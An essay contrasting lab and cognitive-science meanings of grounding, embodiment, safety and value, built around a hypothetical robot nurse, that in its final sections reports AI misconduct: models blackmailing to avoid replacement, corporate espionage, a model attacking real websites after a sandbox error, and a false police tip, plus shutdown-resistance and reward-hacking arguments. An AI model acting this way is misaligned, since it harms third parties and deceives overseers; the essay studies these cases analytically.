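A company that advertises "grounded" answers usually means that its chatbot draws on documents or search results that users can check. Other machine-learning researchers use the word for linking text to images. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding and calls a link to stores of knowledge epistemic grounding. A language model encodes words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The paper argues that connecting these vectors to a database or to more vectors doesn't explain how any of them come to be about something. That would take referential grounding, a connection to the world itself.

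For roboticists such as Wulff and colleagues, grounding means relating words and images to where objects are and what the robot does with them. Enactivists such as Birhane and McGann require more. Their paper *Large Models of What?* (2024) describes language as something people do together, with bodies and with something at stake. They think its simplest form is closer to playing with a baby who can't yet talk than to producing grammatical sentences. Yet they also write that a model's output is grounded in the statistics of earlier text, so the weaker sense appears even in a paper that denies that these models use language as people do.

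An engineer may call a chatbot's advice on dehydration "grounded" if every claim matches a medical leaflet that the chatbot cites. For an enactivist, grounding requires bodily experience, so the advice isn't grounded because the chatbot has never been thirsty. When an enactivist objects that language models lack grounding, an engineer may answer with a list of accurate citations, and each will think the other has missed the point. Bodily experience doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a thirsty sailor may believe that seawater will help.

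### Embodiment

Many engineers use "body" to mean whatever lets a system sense and move things. Wulff and colleagues, for example, place their work within embodied AI. Their data come from a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table, and their model represents the arm's movements as a series of two-dimensional coordinates.

Rafiee and Sutton object that robots built this way often use the body only to carry out plans computed elsewhere. In soft robotics, the body can replace some of that computation. For example, a flexible gripper can fold around a piece of fruit without the robot first calculating the fruit's exact shape.

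They leave open whether "a software agent with tools and APIs" (interfaces through which one program uses another) could count as embodied. An agent that edits files, runs code and reads the error messages acts and encounters the consequences, which is part of what theorists of embodiment ask for.

Enactivists often use "embodied" to mean having a living body, which has to keep itself alive. For Birhane and McGann, that work never ends, because acting uses energy and makes the body hungry again. A robot arm is not embodied in this sense, though engineers would say it is.

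The ambiguity matters when someone claims that an AI must be embodied to care about anything. A lab might respond by connecting a language model to a robot. The robot would supply cameras and motors, but it would not have to do anything to keep existing. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance for a machine would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills up to date, but they don't choose between these.

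### Safety

For roboticists, safety means first of all that nobody gets crushed, cut or burned. They limit a robot arm's speed and force, fence it off, or make it stop when someone comes close. At the labs, safety includes refusing harmful requests, which Li and colleagues tested, and preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

"This model is safe because it can't touch anyone" may be true if "safe" means unable to cause physical injury, but false if it means unable to escape human control, since a program without a body could still break into computer networks. Conversely, a circular saw can injure its user but can't escape human control.

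A roboticist who sees a language model's good safety scores might let it control a robot arm, although refusing harmful requests doesn't show that the arm will stop in time. Someone at a machine-learning lab might trust a robot's safety certificate too much, because a test of braking or contact force doesn't examine what the system is trying to do.

The remedies can also conflict. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence. A robot that hits a bystander it failed to see is incompetent, and better vision would help. A system plotting to escape control is dangerous because it is competent, so improving its abilities could make matters worse. Jha and colleagues apply this distinction to language models that state falsehoods. Fewer false statements would help users, but researchers worried about a takeover may not welcome the improvement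 unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues do not measure how often this possible conflict arises. Greater competence can reduce both dangers if a system's aims are sound.

### The five words compared

Usage overlaps, since some lab researchers study brain-like representations and many roboticists train with numerical rewards.

| Word | Common sense at the labs | Sense in cognitive science or robotics |
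|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Fit with human values or intentions; the post-training meant to achieve it | Similar representations in a brain and a network; a robot's words matching its actions; speakers converging on shared phrasing |
| Reward | A number used to adjust a model in training | Something an animal seeks, either innately or through learning |
| Grounding | Links from words to documents or images | Links from words to objects and actions, or to bodily experience |
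| Embodiment | Control of a robot or, more loosely, of software tools | A body that shapes thinking, or a living body that maintains itself |
| Safety | Refusal of harmful requests; no catastrophic loss of control | No physical injury |

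## What a value is: preference, biological need or social agreement

People who want to align AI with human values mean at least three things by "value". Many at the labs treat a value as a preference that people show in their choices. Heylighen and others who start from biology trace values to what keeps a living thing alive. A third group, which includes cognitive scientists and several researchers at Google DeepMind, looks for standards that everyone affected could agree on. Most of the alignment papers that Ahmed and colleagues surveyed don't define the word.

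A case from *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the differences. Its 524 participants, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, judged Lena, who nurses a patient at home in 2035. In half of the versions Lena is a robot. The patient, Mrs M., has a physical illness but a clear mind, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains how it affects her immunity and stamina, and then either respects the refusal or tells Mrs M. that she will have to take it.

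### The value function in reinforcement learning

A roboticist who says that a machine has learned a "value" may mean none of these things. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its present situation onwards:

V(s) = the expected total of r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + …

Here s is the situation, r1, r2 and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

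In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind on more than 7,000 hours of recordings of robots, simulations and people. It predicts how many seconds remain until a task is finished. If each second subtracts one point, the value is minus the number of seconds left. When the team turned these predictions into rewards for robots learning by trial and error, the success rate was 72.5%, compared with 52.5% for the best competing method.

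Suppose Lena's task is to give Mrs M. the pill. The predicted time to finish might be ten seconds if Mrs M. lifts the cup and several minutes if she pushes it away, so her refusal would count only as a delay. A designer could add a penalty for pressing her to take it, but would first have to decide, on other grounds, that pressing her is wrong.

### Values as preferences

A preference, in the economist's sense, is just a ranking of options. To train a model on rankings, labs need numbers, and in RLHF they usually get them from the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, r, and that people choose the better answer more reliably when the gap between two scores is larger. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out the formula, in which exp is the exponential function:

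P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%. Suppose raters compare two ways for Lena to respond, A (respect the refusal) and B (insist), and 75% choose A. Then exp(−(rA − rB)) must equal one third, so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Only the gap has meaning, because adding ten to both scores would leave the percentages the same.

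The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 75% of raters prefer B to a third response, C, the two gaps add up to about 2.20, and 90% should prefer A to C. But people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

The 75% figure also conceals why the raters disagreed. Perhaps every rater is torn and would choose A three times out of four. Perhaps three-quarters of them would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. Or half favour A, while the other half think neither is better and guess because the form demands an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many people take part. Putting the question to the same person twice helps, as their model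 implies:

| What lies behind the 75% | Same rater gives different answers | Two raters give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater is torn | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Two fixed camps | 0% | 37.5% |
| Half favour A, half guess | 25% | 37.5% |

Repeated questions can't identify the guessers, because a mixture of firm and hesitant raters could also produce 25%. Identifying them requires a form that lets raters decline to choose. The method also assumes that people answer afresh each time, but an unsure rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it and look certain. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data.

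What Lena's designers should do depends on why the raters disagree. If each rater is torn between the options, averaging their answers may be good enough. If the raters split into groups that disagree, it may be better to ask each patient in advance how they want Lena to treat them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to consider how subjective a task is before they dismiss disagreement as error. But a robot trained only to maximise its score would respect the refusal every time, so the quarter of raters who chose B would have no influence on its behaviour.

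The result also depends on what participants are asked. Participants in Soares and colleagues' study found respecting the refusal more acceptable than insisting (5.16 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale) and much warmer (4.88 against 3.39). Yet they rated the Lena who insisted as slightly more competent (5.14 against 4.83) and more trustworthy (5.37 against 5.11). A reward model trained on judgements of trustworthiness might therefore push a robot towards overriding patients. The study is only a rough guide to what raters would choose, because each participant saw only one version. Participants were also volunteers, and many had never needed nursing care.

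### Values as what keeps a living system going

Heylighen also describes values as preferences, but "systematic" ones, meaning criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. He traces them to an organism's need to stay alive, which makes things good or bad for it depending on whether they help or hinder its survival.

Over many generations, natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries, because the berries kill them. An animal that finds the berries bitter spits them out before they can kill it. Donald Campbell, who founded the evolutionary study of knowledge, called inner mechanisms like this sense of taste "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for selection by death.

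Vicarious selectors can be wrong. Some poisonous fruit tastes sweet, for example. Evolution has added others that work further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while sight and imagination let it avoid the bush altogether. In people, beliefs and social norms are also vicarious selectors. Heylighen emphasises that these selectors never combine into a single score. Each deals with its own part of a situation, and people resolve conflicts between them through something like an inner discussion.

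This conflicts with the idea behind the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a single score. The model can still be useful, though, because a single score can predict someone's choices if they are fairly consistent, even if the brain contains no such score.

Suppose Mrs M.'s medicine is bitter. Her sense of taste rejects it as it would a poisonous berry, which is a false alarm if the medicine works, while her knowledge of her illness inclines her to take it. Separating these two responses is more useful to Lena than a vote among raters, because it suggests that Mrs M. objects to the taste and not to the treatment, so a coated tablet might solve the problem.

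If Mrs M. still refuses, biology doesn't determine what Lena should do. If survival were the only standard, Lena should insist. But people turn down treatment for reasons of faith or dignity, and explaining how a value evolved doesn't show that it should outweigh other values. Heylighen's theory allows for this, since he thinks people can consciously set goals beyond their present situation. The theory does identify who has something at stake, because Mrs M. may become more ill, while Lena loses nothing either way unless a machine can have needs of its own, which is a separate dispute.

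### The case against preferentism

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are evidence of what people value but should not be the target of alignment. They call the dominant view preferentism and divide it into four theses. Most alignment methods assume at least two of them.

According to one thesis about human behaviour, people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The Bradley–Terry model is a version of this thesis that allows for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many human mistakes are systematic, and that some options can't be ranked at all. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom may find neither better, but not consider them equal either. A ranking also leaves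 out reasons. Mrs M. might refuse the pill because it tastes bad, because it makes her drowsy, or because she suspects it is the wrong one. Her ranking is the same in each case, but Lena ought to respond differently.

The next thesis holds that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood, and that AI systems should do the same. But this standard doesn't determine which preferences are worth having. It can also create bad incentives. An assistant that maximises its total reward across all conversations could gain by persuading users to ask for easier things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have preferences only within a given context and none about which context they are in, though they admit it remains unclear how to do this at scale.

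Preferentists also hold that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, which leaves open which preferences count. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence and separates short-term wants from practical goals, from people's sense of who they are, and from their most general values. Mrs M. wants to avoid an unpleasant medicine, hopes to regain her strength, and may see herself as someone who makes her own decisions. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking about a preference can change it. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survived but not when told how many died, although the odds were identical. So Lena's explanation may partly create the preference she is supposed to respect.

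A system could instead aim for what a person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps when people are mistaken, but not when their values change, because then neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed.

The last thesis extends the idea to many people, whose preferences the system should combine. Its theoretical support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, share the same beliefs, and the system never goes against a unanimous preference, then its utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

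U(x) = w1U1(x) + w2U2(x) + … + wnUn(x)

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and choosing them requires comparing one person's gains with another's. If ratings are instead decided by simple majority and most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on those ratings will probably reproduce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give the people most at risk of harm more weight, or even a veto.

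They accept that a single reward score may be enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much comfort is worth how much money. They object to using one for a general assistant that deals with many people over a long time.

Their alternative is that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Nursing already has such standards. According to Soares and colleagues, the International Council of Nurses' code recognises a patient's right to refuse any treatment. Nurses should give patients the information they need and consider whether an impairment affects their judgement. Mrs M. has no such impairment, so Lena should explain the risks and then accept her decision, even if a new group of raters would prefer her to insist. But a nurses' organisation wrote the code, so it is better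 evidence of what nurses accept than of what patients would agree to.

### Resource-rational contractualism

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues try to turn agreement into a procedure a machine could follow. Zhi-Xuan and several Google DeepMind researchers are co-authors. The idea comes from cognitive science, where Levine and others have proposed that people make many moral judgements by estimating what everyone involved would agree to.

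Contractualism is the view that the right thing to do is what the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally they would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. To score a possible agreement, x, Levine and colleagues multiply everyone's gains, a measure that comes from the mathematician John Nash:

Δu1(x) × Δu2(x) × … × ΔuN(x)

Each Δu is one person's gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose an equal plan gives two people gains of 4 each, while a lopsided plan gives them 9 and 1. The lopsided plan has the larger total (10 against 8), but the equal plan has the larger product (16 against 9). If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero.

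Nobody can hold an ideal negotiation about every decision, so a system needs shortcuts. It can simulate the negotiation or rely on the result of an earlier one. Instead of judging each case separately, it can also apply a rule or agreed weights for each person's welfare. Levine and colleagues treat a 10 p.m. noise limit as a stored agreement among neighbours. Enforcing the limit serves no purpose on New Year's Eve if every neighbour has agreed to a late party.

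The system then chooses a method, m, by weighing its likely benefit against its cost:

choose the m with the highest expected value of (product of gains under m − cost of m)

Effort here includes computing and consulting people. Suppose, for illustration, that following a rule would produce a benefit of 14 and take 1 unit of effort, while simulating a negotiation would produce a benefit of 16 and take 5. Subtracting effort from benefit leaves 13 for the rule and 11 for the simulation, so the rule is better. If the benefits were ten times as large and the effort stayed the same, the simulation would be better, by 155 to 139.

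The team tried a simple version on four language models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The models judged 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when it couldn't reach the colleague to ask. In the easy half, breaking the rule did more harm and benefited only the rule-breaker, while in the hard half it did little harm and benefited everyone. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy stories and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but produced the most text. When the models could choose between the two methods, their accuracy and the length of their responses fell in between.

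The experiment shows that language models can carry out the contractualist procedure and can save some effort by choosing when to use it. The accuracy figures don't show that contractualism gives morally correct answers, because Levine and colleagues used the theory to decide which answers counted as correct. In every hard story, the answer scored as correct was to break the rule. They also instructed the models, in the negotiation prompt, to treat whatever the bargainers agreed on as the moral answer.

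Under the team's prompt, Lena would respond to an ordinary refusal by following the rule that a competent patient may say no. If the case were unusual and the stakes high, perhaps because a missed dose could kill Mrs M., Lena would simulate a negotiation between Mrs M., her family and her doctor. That might produce a plan that suits everyone, such as a liquid version of the medicine.

It might also lead to the conclusion that a fully informed Mrs M. would have agreed to the pill, although the real Mrs M. has just refused it. Levine and colleagues place actual negotiation closest to their ideal, so Lena should presumably talk to her again. But the prompt they tested has no such safeguard, and it instructs the model to set aside earlier assumptions about rights. Imagined consent is reasonable evidence when a person can't be reached, but much weaker when they are present and refusing.

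Whether Mrs M. gains also depends on the starting point. If Lena would otherwise accept the refusal, an unwanted pill may leave Mrs M. worse off in her own view. If the alternative is a hospital where staff would force the pill on her, taking it at home counts as a gain. The theory also needs a way to measure gains. Levine and colleagues use people's preferences or welfare, but allow other measures. Preferences are therefore still inputs to the bargain, and they are still difficult to measure.

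### How far written principles answer the critique

Lab researchers can reply that preferences are measurable. They can collect many thousands of comparisons and test a reward model on new ones, whereas nobody can observe an ideal negotiation. This is an advantage, but raters can disagree a lot even when the overall result is stable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, each judged by both crowdworkers and screened experts. The two groups differed substantially on individual comparisons, yet they ranked the six models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement had an 86% chance of changing the ranking. Few public datasets record which rater made which judgment, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a 75% vote comes from two groups with different preferences.

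The labs can also reply that they already go beyond preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. Raters in RLHF usually judge answers by standards for an assistant, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, rather than by what they would personally enjoy. Written principles, like those Anthropic uses to train Claude, make these standards explicit. Levine and colleagues describe a related method, deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written policies before it answers.

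This largely answers the criticism that labs aim to satisfy whatever a user wants. A principle such as "explain the risks, then respect a competent patient's refusal" gives Lena a suitable standard. Patients and nurses can also read and object to it, which they can't easily do with a score gap of 1.10.

It doesn't fully answer the objection to single scores. When a reward model judges the answers, it still reduces any conflict between Mrs M.'s health and her independence to one number. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise, which gives each named value its own reward and represents a person's value system as the weights on those rewards. Someone who gives independence a weight of 0.7 and health 0.3 would want Lena to accept the refusal if the two options were otherwise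 evenly matched. The weights show where people differ, but the method still assumes that enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. So far the team has tested it only in simulations of firefighting and route choice.

Written principles can be too vague to determine what a model should do. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is told to be helpful and then asked for the answers to a take-home exam. Helping could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas, and the instruction doesn't specify which. They add that patching the text after a failure can cause new problems elsewhere. Anthropic's 2026 constitution partly meets this objection by giving reasons and an order of priority. But readers can't tell from the document whether a model has learned the reasons or only the wording.

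Edelman and colleagues want to represent values together with the reasons for them and the links between them. One existing method interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice. People asked about Lena might mention whether Mrs M. understands the danger or feels that someone has listened to her. A designer could learn more from these answers than from a vote for "autonomy". Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical. Their paper shares several authors with the other two critiques, so the three represent one school of thought more than independent support for the same conclusion.

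The reply is weakest on social agreement, because a company can write sensible principles without negotiating them with the people affected. Companies can consult the public, but one attempt produced the principle "The AI should be fun", which Edelman and colleagues consider impossible to apply consistently. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of properties that no system may violate, with room for different values above it. It accepts that this floor would overrule many of people's preferences. Someone would still have to decide whether the floor includes Mrs M.'s right to refuse her medicine.

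## Whether an AI without a body can have goals of its own

Lena, the robot nurse, loses nothing if Mrs M. refuses her medicine. Enactivists think this is why a machine like Lena has no goals of its own, however well it carries out the ones people give it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it, only if it has to keep itself going.
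2. Language models don't keep themselves going.
3. Language models therefore have no goals of their own.

By this argument, an AI would need more than a body to have goals of its own; it would have to be much closer to being alive. Heylighen describes a robot's body as mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity for its batteries. Candia-Rivera (2026) writes in *Interoceptive machine framework* that even machines with bodies act "without genuine concern", because their designers impose the objectives.

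People who accept that an AI needs a body to have goals of its own draw opposite conclusions about safety. Heylighen takes this view as a reason not to fear that AI will turn on humanity. *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Michael Cannon, starts from the same ideas and concludes that an AI will share human values to the extent that it is the same kind of being as a human.

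### How staying alive creates goals

A living cell makes the membrane and proteins that keep it running, which lets it make more of them. Enactivists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Cannon notes that several of them trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that an organism, unlike a machine, is both cause and effect of itself.

A self-producing network can fail at any time. Its components tend to lead it towards dissolution, and the organisation of the whole has to counteract this tendency, which Birhane and McGann call precariousness. Unlike a stone, a cell falls apart if it does nothing.

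A cell has to distinguish what helps it from what harms it. It lets food in through its membrane and pushes waste out. A bacterium that senses less food ahead, or more poison, changes direction until conditions improve. This is sense-making, an organism's grasp of what matters to its own continued existence. Nobody assigned the bacterium the task of finding sugar, which is food only to organisms that can use it.

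These examples are good evidence that self-maintenance is one source of goals, but not that it is the only one. People also pursue goals that don't help them survive, as when they go on hunger strike or plant trees that will mature after their death. Heylighen would answer that humans can consciously choose goals beyond their present situation, and that this ability grew out of the older drive to survive. That may well be how people came to have goals, but it leaves open whether something with a different history could acquire them another way.

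Birhane and McGann say that precariousness arises in skilled movement and in dealings between people as well as in metabolism, since a conversation can break down much as a body can. If that is enough to give a system something at stake, a machine might not need a metabolism to have goals of its own. They don't accept this, because they think the aims people pursue in conversation ultimately depend on the needs of a living body.

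The premise about language models is easier to check. They run in data centres that other people maintain. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, and Cannon accepts that machines exchange energy with their surroundings as organisms do. But Heylighen points out that if the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. The model has no activity between prompts that anyone could disturb, and a conversation doesn't change its trained connections. Heylighen calls such systems allopoietic, meaning they produce something other than themselves, and allotelic, meaning any goals they form serve a goal somebody else supplied.

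The premise requires a system to produce the parts it consists of, and today's language models don't do that. Dependence on others alone can't disqualify them, because a patient on a ventilator depends on others and still has goals. An enactivist would reply that the patient's cells go on producing themselves. Plenty of ordinary software restarts itself after a crash, but nobody supposes that it wants to live, so the ability to restart isn't enough for a system to have goals.

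### Language skills that the theory had ruled out

Language models' fluency is the harder problem for enactivists. Embodied theorists long held that a system without a living being's perspective couldn't use language competently. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that either language models are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or competent language doesn't require sense-making.

The paper replies to a 2024 book chapter by Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who maintain that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant in a situation. It argues that much of the support for this position came from earlier AI's failures at common sense, which language models have overcome in practice. It adds that saying competence can exist without sense-making would make Frank and his co-authors' claim that human thinking is bound up with lived experience look weaker, because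 a machine could then do much of that thinking with no experience. The paper therefore proposes counting language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a body of sorts supplied by technology.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt suggests a way out of the dilemma by distinguishing an utterance's context, the human life around it, from its "co-text", the words around it. A model has only co-text. It does remarkably well because people wrote the text while making sense of their lives, and their writing carries the patterns of that activity. If Durt is right, competent language does depend on sense-making, but the people who wrote the training data have already done it. This would considerably weaken both the dilemma and the inference from a model's fluency to its having a point of view. Anyone who adopts Durt's answer therefore needs other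 evidence of what the model is.

Birhane and McGann argue that language models lack embodiment, participation and precariousness, and that their current design is probably incompatible with all three. They compare using a chatbot to playing a video game that generates endless new landscape wherever the player walks. The landscape has no reliable connection to any real place, and its objects blur when the player looks at them closely. They also write that a chatbot is no more a collaborator to its user than clay is to a sculptor.

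Some of Birhane and McGann's evidence is dated. They illustrate how models lose track of a discussion with a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023, whereas Heylighen, writing in 2026, describes models that keep track of the assumptions and intentions raised earlier in a long exchange. Birhane and McGann also accuse AI developers of assuming that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning, objects that he knows of nobody who would argue for either assumption. His objection doesn't refute their main point, since a model could lack a stake in the conversation whatever its developers assume about language.

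In a footnote, Birhane and McGann also call concerns about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity, "spurious". They worry more that people who get used to brushing off machines will treat one another worse. But a system could be dangerous without being a speaker in their sense, so their account of language can't by itself show that concerns about existential risk are misplaced.

### Where the standard of success comes from

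Rafiee and Sutton object that a language model neither judges its own success nor sets the standard for it. They also ask whether other kinds of AI do either, and use the answers to place these systems on a scale.

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, including language models | No, it depends on outside signals | Human data and labels |
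| Classical planning program | Only by checking whether preset conditions hold | The designer |
| Control system | Yes, by its present distance from a target | The designer |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including by delayed results | The designer's reward function |
| Living organism | Yes | Its need to maintain itself |

A program that learns chess by reinforcement can learn that giving up its queen was a good move because checkmate followed ten moves later. Rafiee and Sutton see this kind of learning as an important part of what enactivists mean by normativity, although a person still decided that checkmate earns a reward.

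Language models no longer fit neatly into the top row, because labs now also train them by reinforcement on the results of their work. This moves them down the table but doesn't change who sets the standard. Researchers have tried to reduce the designer's control through intrinsic motivation, for example by rewarding a program whenever its predictions improve, so that it seeks out things it can learn from. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress but think that autonomy in the full enactive sense has not yet been achieved.

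An outside origin can't be the whole objection, though, because natural selection gave the bacterium its taste for sugar, just as parents and neighbours give children many of their values. The remaining difference is that the bacterium dies if it gets things wrong, while a chess program can lose every game unharmed. Some embodied-cognition researchers have begun building machines to test whether engineers could give one a comparable stake, and whether they should.

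### Heylighen's case against rogue AI

Heylighen argues that natural selection gave animals a drive to get resources and keep them from rivals, because animals compete for food and mates. He sees the same drive in the pecking orders of social animals and in human wars and coups. He is reassured that developers and users instead select AI systems for usefulness, which favours submissive systems. He therefore worries more about flattery, and about chatbots that have encouraged vulnerable people in paranoia, psychosis or suicide.

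The usual case for fearing rogue AI, however, rests on two claims that Nick Bostrom popularized, neither of which requires a lust for power. According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Cannon quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

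Both claims apply equally to a borrowed goal, so the enactive argument doesn't refute them. Heylighen recognises this and makes a separate argument based on the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a machine to consider what matters in a situation without working through everything that might.

Any intelligent system must discard nearly all its options without examining them, and Heylighen thinks it uses values to do so. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could score them all. Organisms have evolved selectors such as taste and pain. Language models have absorbed human values along with human knowledge by learning which continuations of a text are plausible.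 Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with a condemnation.

He therefore argues that intelligence and values can't vary independently in the way the orthogonality thesis requires. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is too far from anything people would find acceptable. If a developer forced a system to maximise paperclips and ignore everything else, it would lose this filter and have too many possibilities to consider. To remove all obstacles, it would need a strategy for each one, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how the strategies interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust.

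The argument shows that no agent can find the perfect plan, but it doesn't rule out finding a good one. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games. Likewise, a machine doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice a person reaching for the off switch. Heylighen grants that rules of thumb can shrink a search, but thinks they depend too much on the kind of problem to work in general.

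A filter for relevance also needn't be moral. A skilled burglar's values lead him to notice locks and alarms and ignore the wallpaper. Heylighen's best argument, and a good one, is that language models will tend to pick up ordinary human scruples because they learn from human writing. But a tendency in one family of machines doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The tendency may also weaken as developers add more training that rewards finishing a task. Heylighen himself warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure invites reward hacking.

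He makes two concessions that narrow his disagreement with the labs. He accepts that a helpful system may take unethical intermediate steps, such as finding material to blackmail a boss who is about to dismiss the user, though he expects guardrails, meaning training to refuse such steps, to deal with obvious cases. He also thinks AI could become dangerous if agents could copy themselves with variations, because selection would then favour the copies that spread best, and these might compete with people for electricity.

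### What models have done without needs

Lab researchers usually define goals by behaviour, so that a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. Heylighen uses a similar test to distinguish living things from balls and rivers, which don't counteract whatever pushes them off course.

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models a job in a fictional company and put an obstacle in their way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages of its findings. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested at least sometimes took seriously harmful actions, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments. It attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic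 reasoning". In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic describes a misaligned model as one that "pursues its own motivation" against a user's instructions, though an enactivist would reject the words "its own".

Anthropic has since offered an explanation that fits the enactive view better. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. On that account, the model met a situation that resembled the start of a familiar story and continued the story, and the drive for self-preservation belonged to characters people had invented.

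This explanation supports Heylighen's view of what language models are but weakens his case that they are safe. He argues that models produce plausible continuations, and many stories could plausibly continue with a threatened machine fighting back. He briefly allows for this problem when he says that nothing in a model's training would suggest turning people into paperclips "except perhaps" commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

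Research on a model's internal activity complicates the question of whether an AI without a body can have goals of its own. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes tests of an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model worked as an email assistant called Alex. The messages it read showed that the company would soon replace it and that the chief technology officer was having an affair, and it drafted a plan to use the affair as leverage. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. They labelled this pattern "desperation".

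Heylighen says that when a model writes that it is upset, nothing has changed in its internal functioning. This claim is too strong if a measurable internal state intensifies during the task and changes what the model does next. He can still argue that the state leaves no trace once the conversation is gone, and that a state with the same effects as desperation need not involve any feeling.

Two reports from autumn 2026 concern the real internet rather than fictional companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers security tests in which an outside partner told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it did have access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. The models were doing the exercise and believed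 what the testers had told them, and had not set out to escape.

In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, with a form for tips to the police. It submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions barred logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not address forms in general. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

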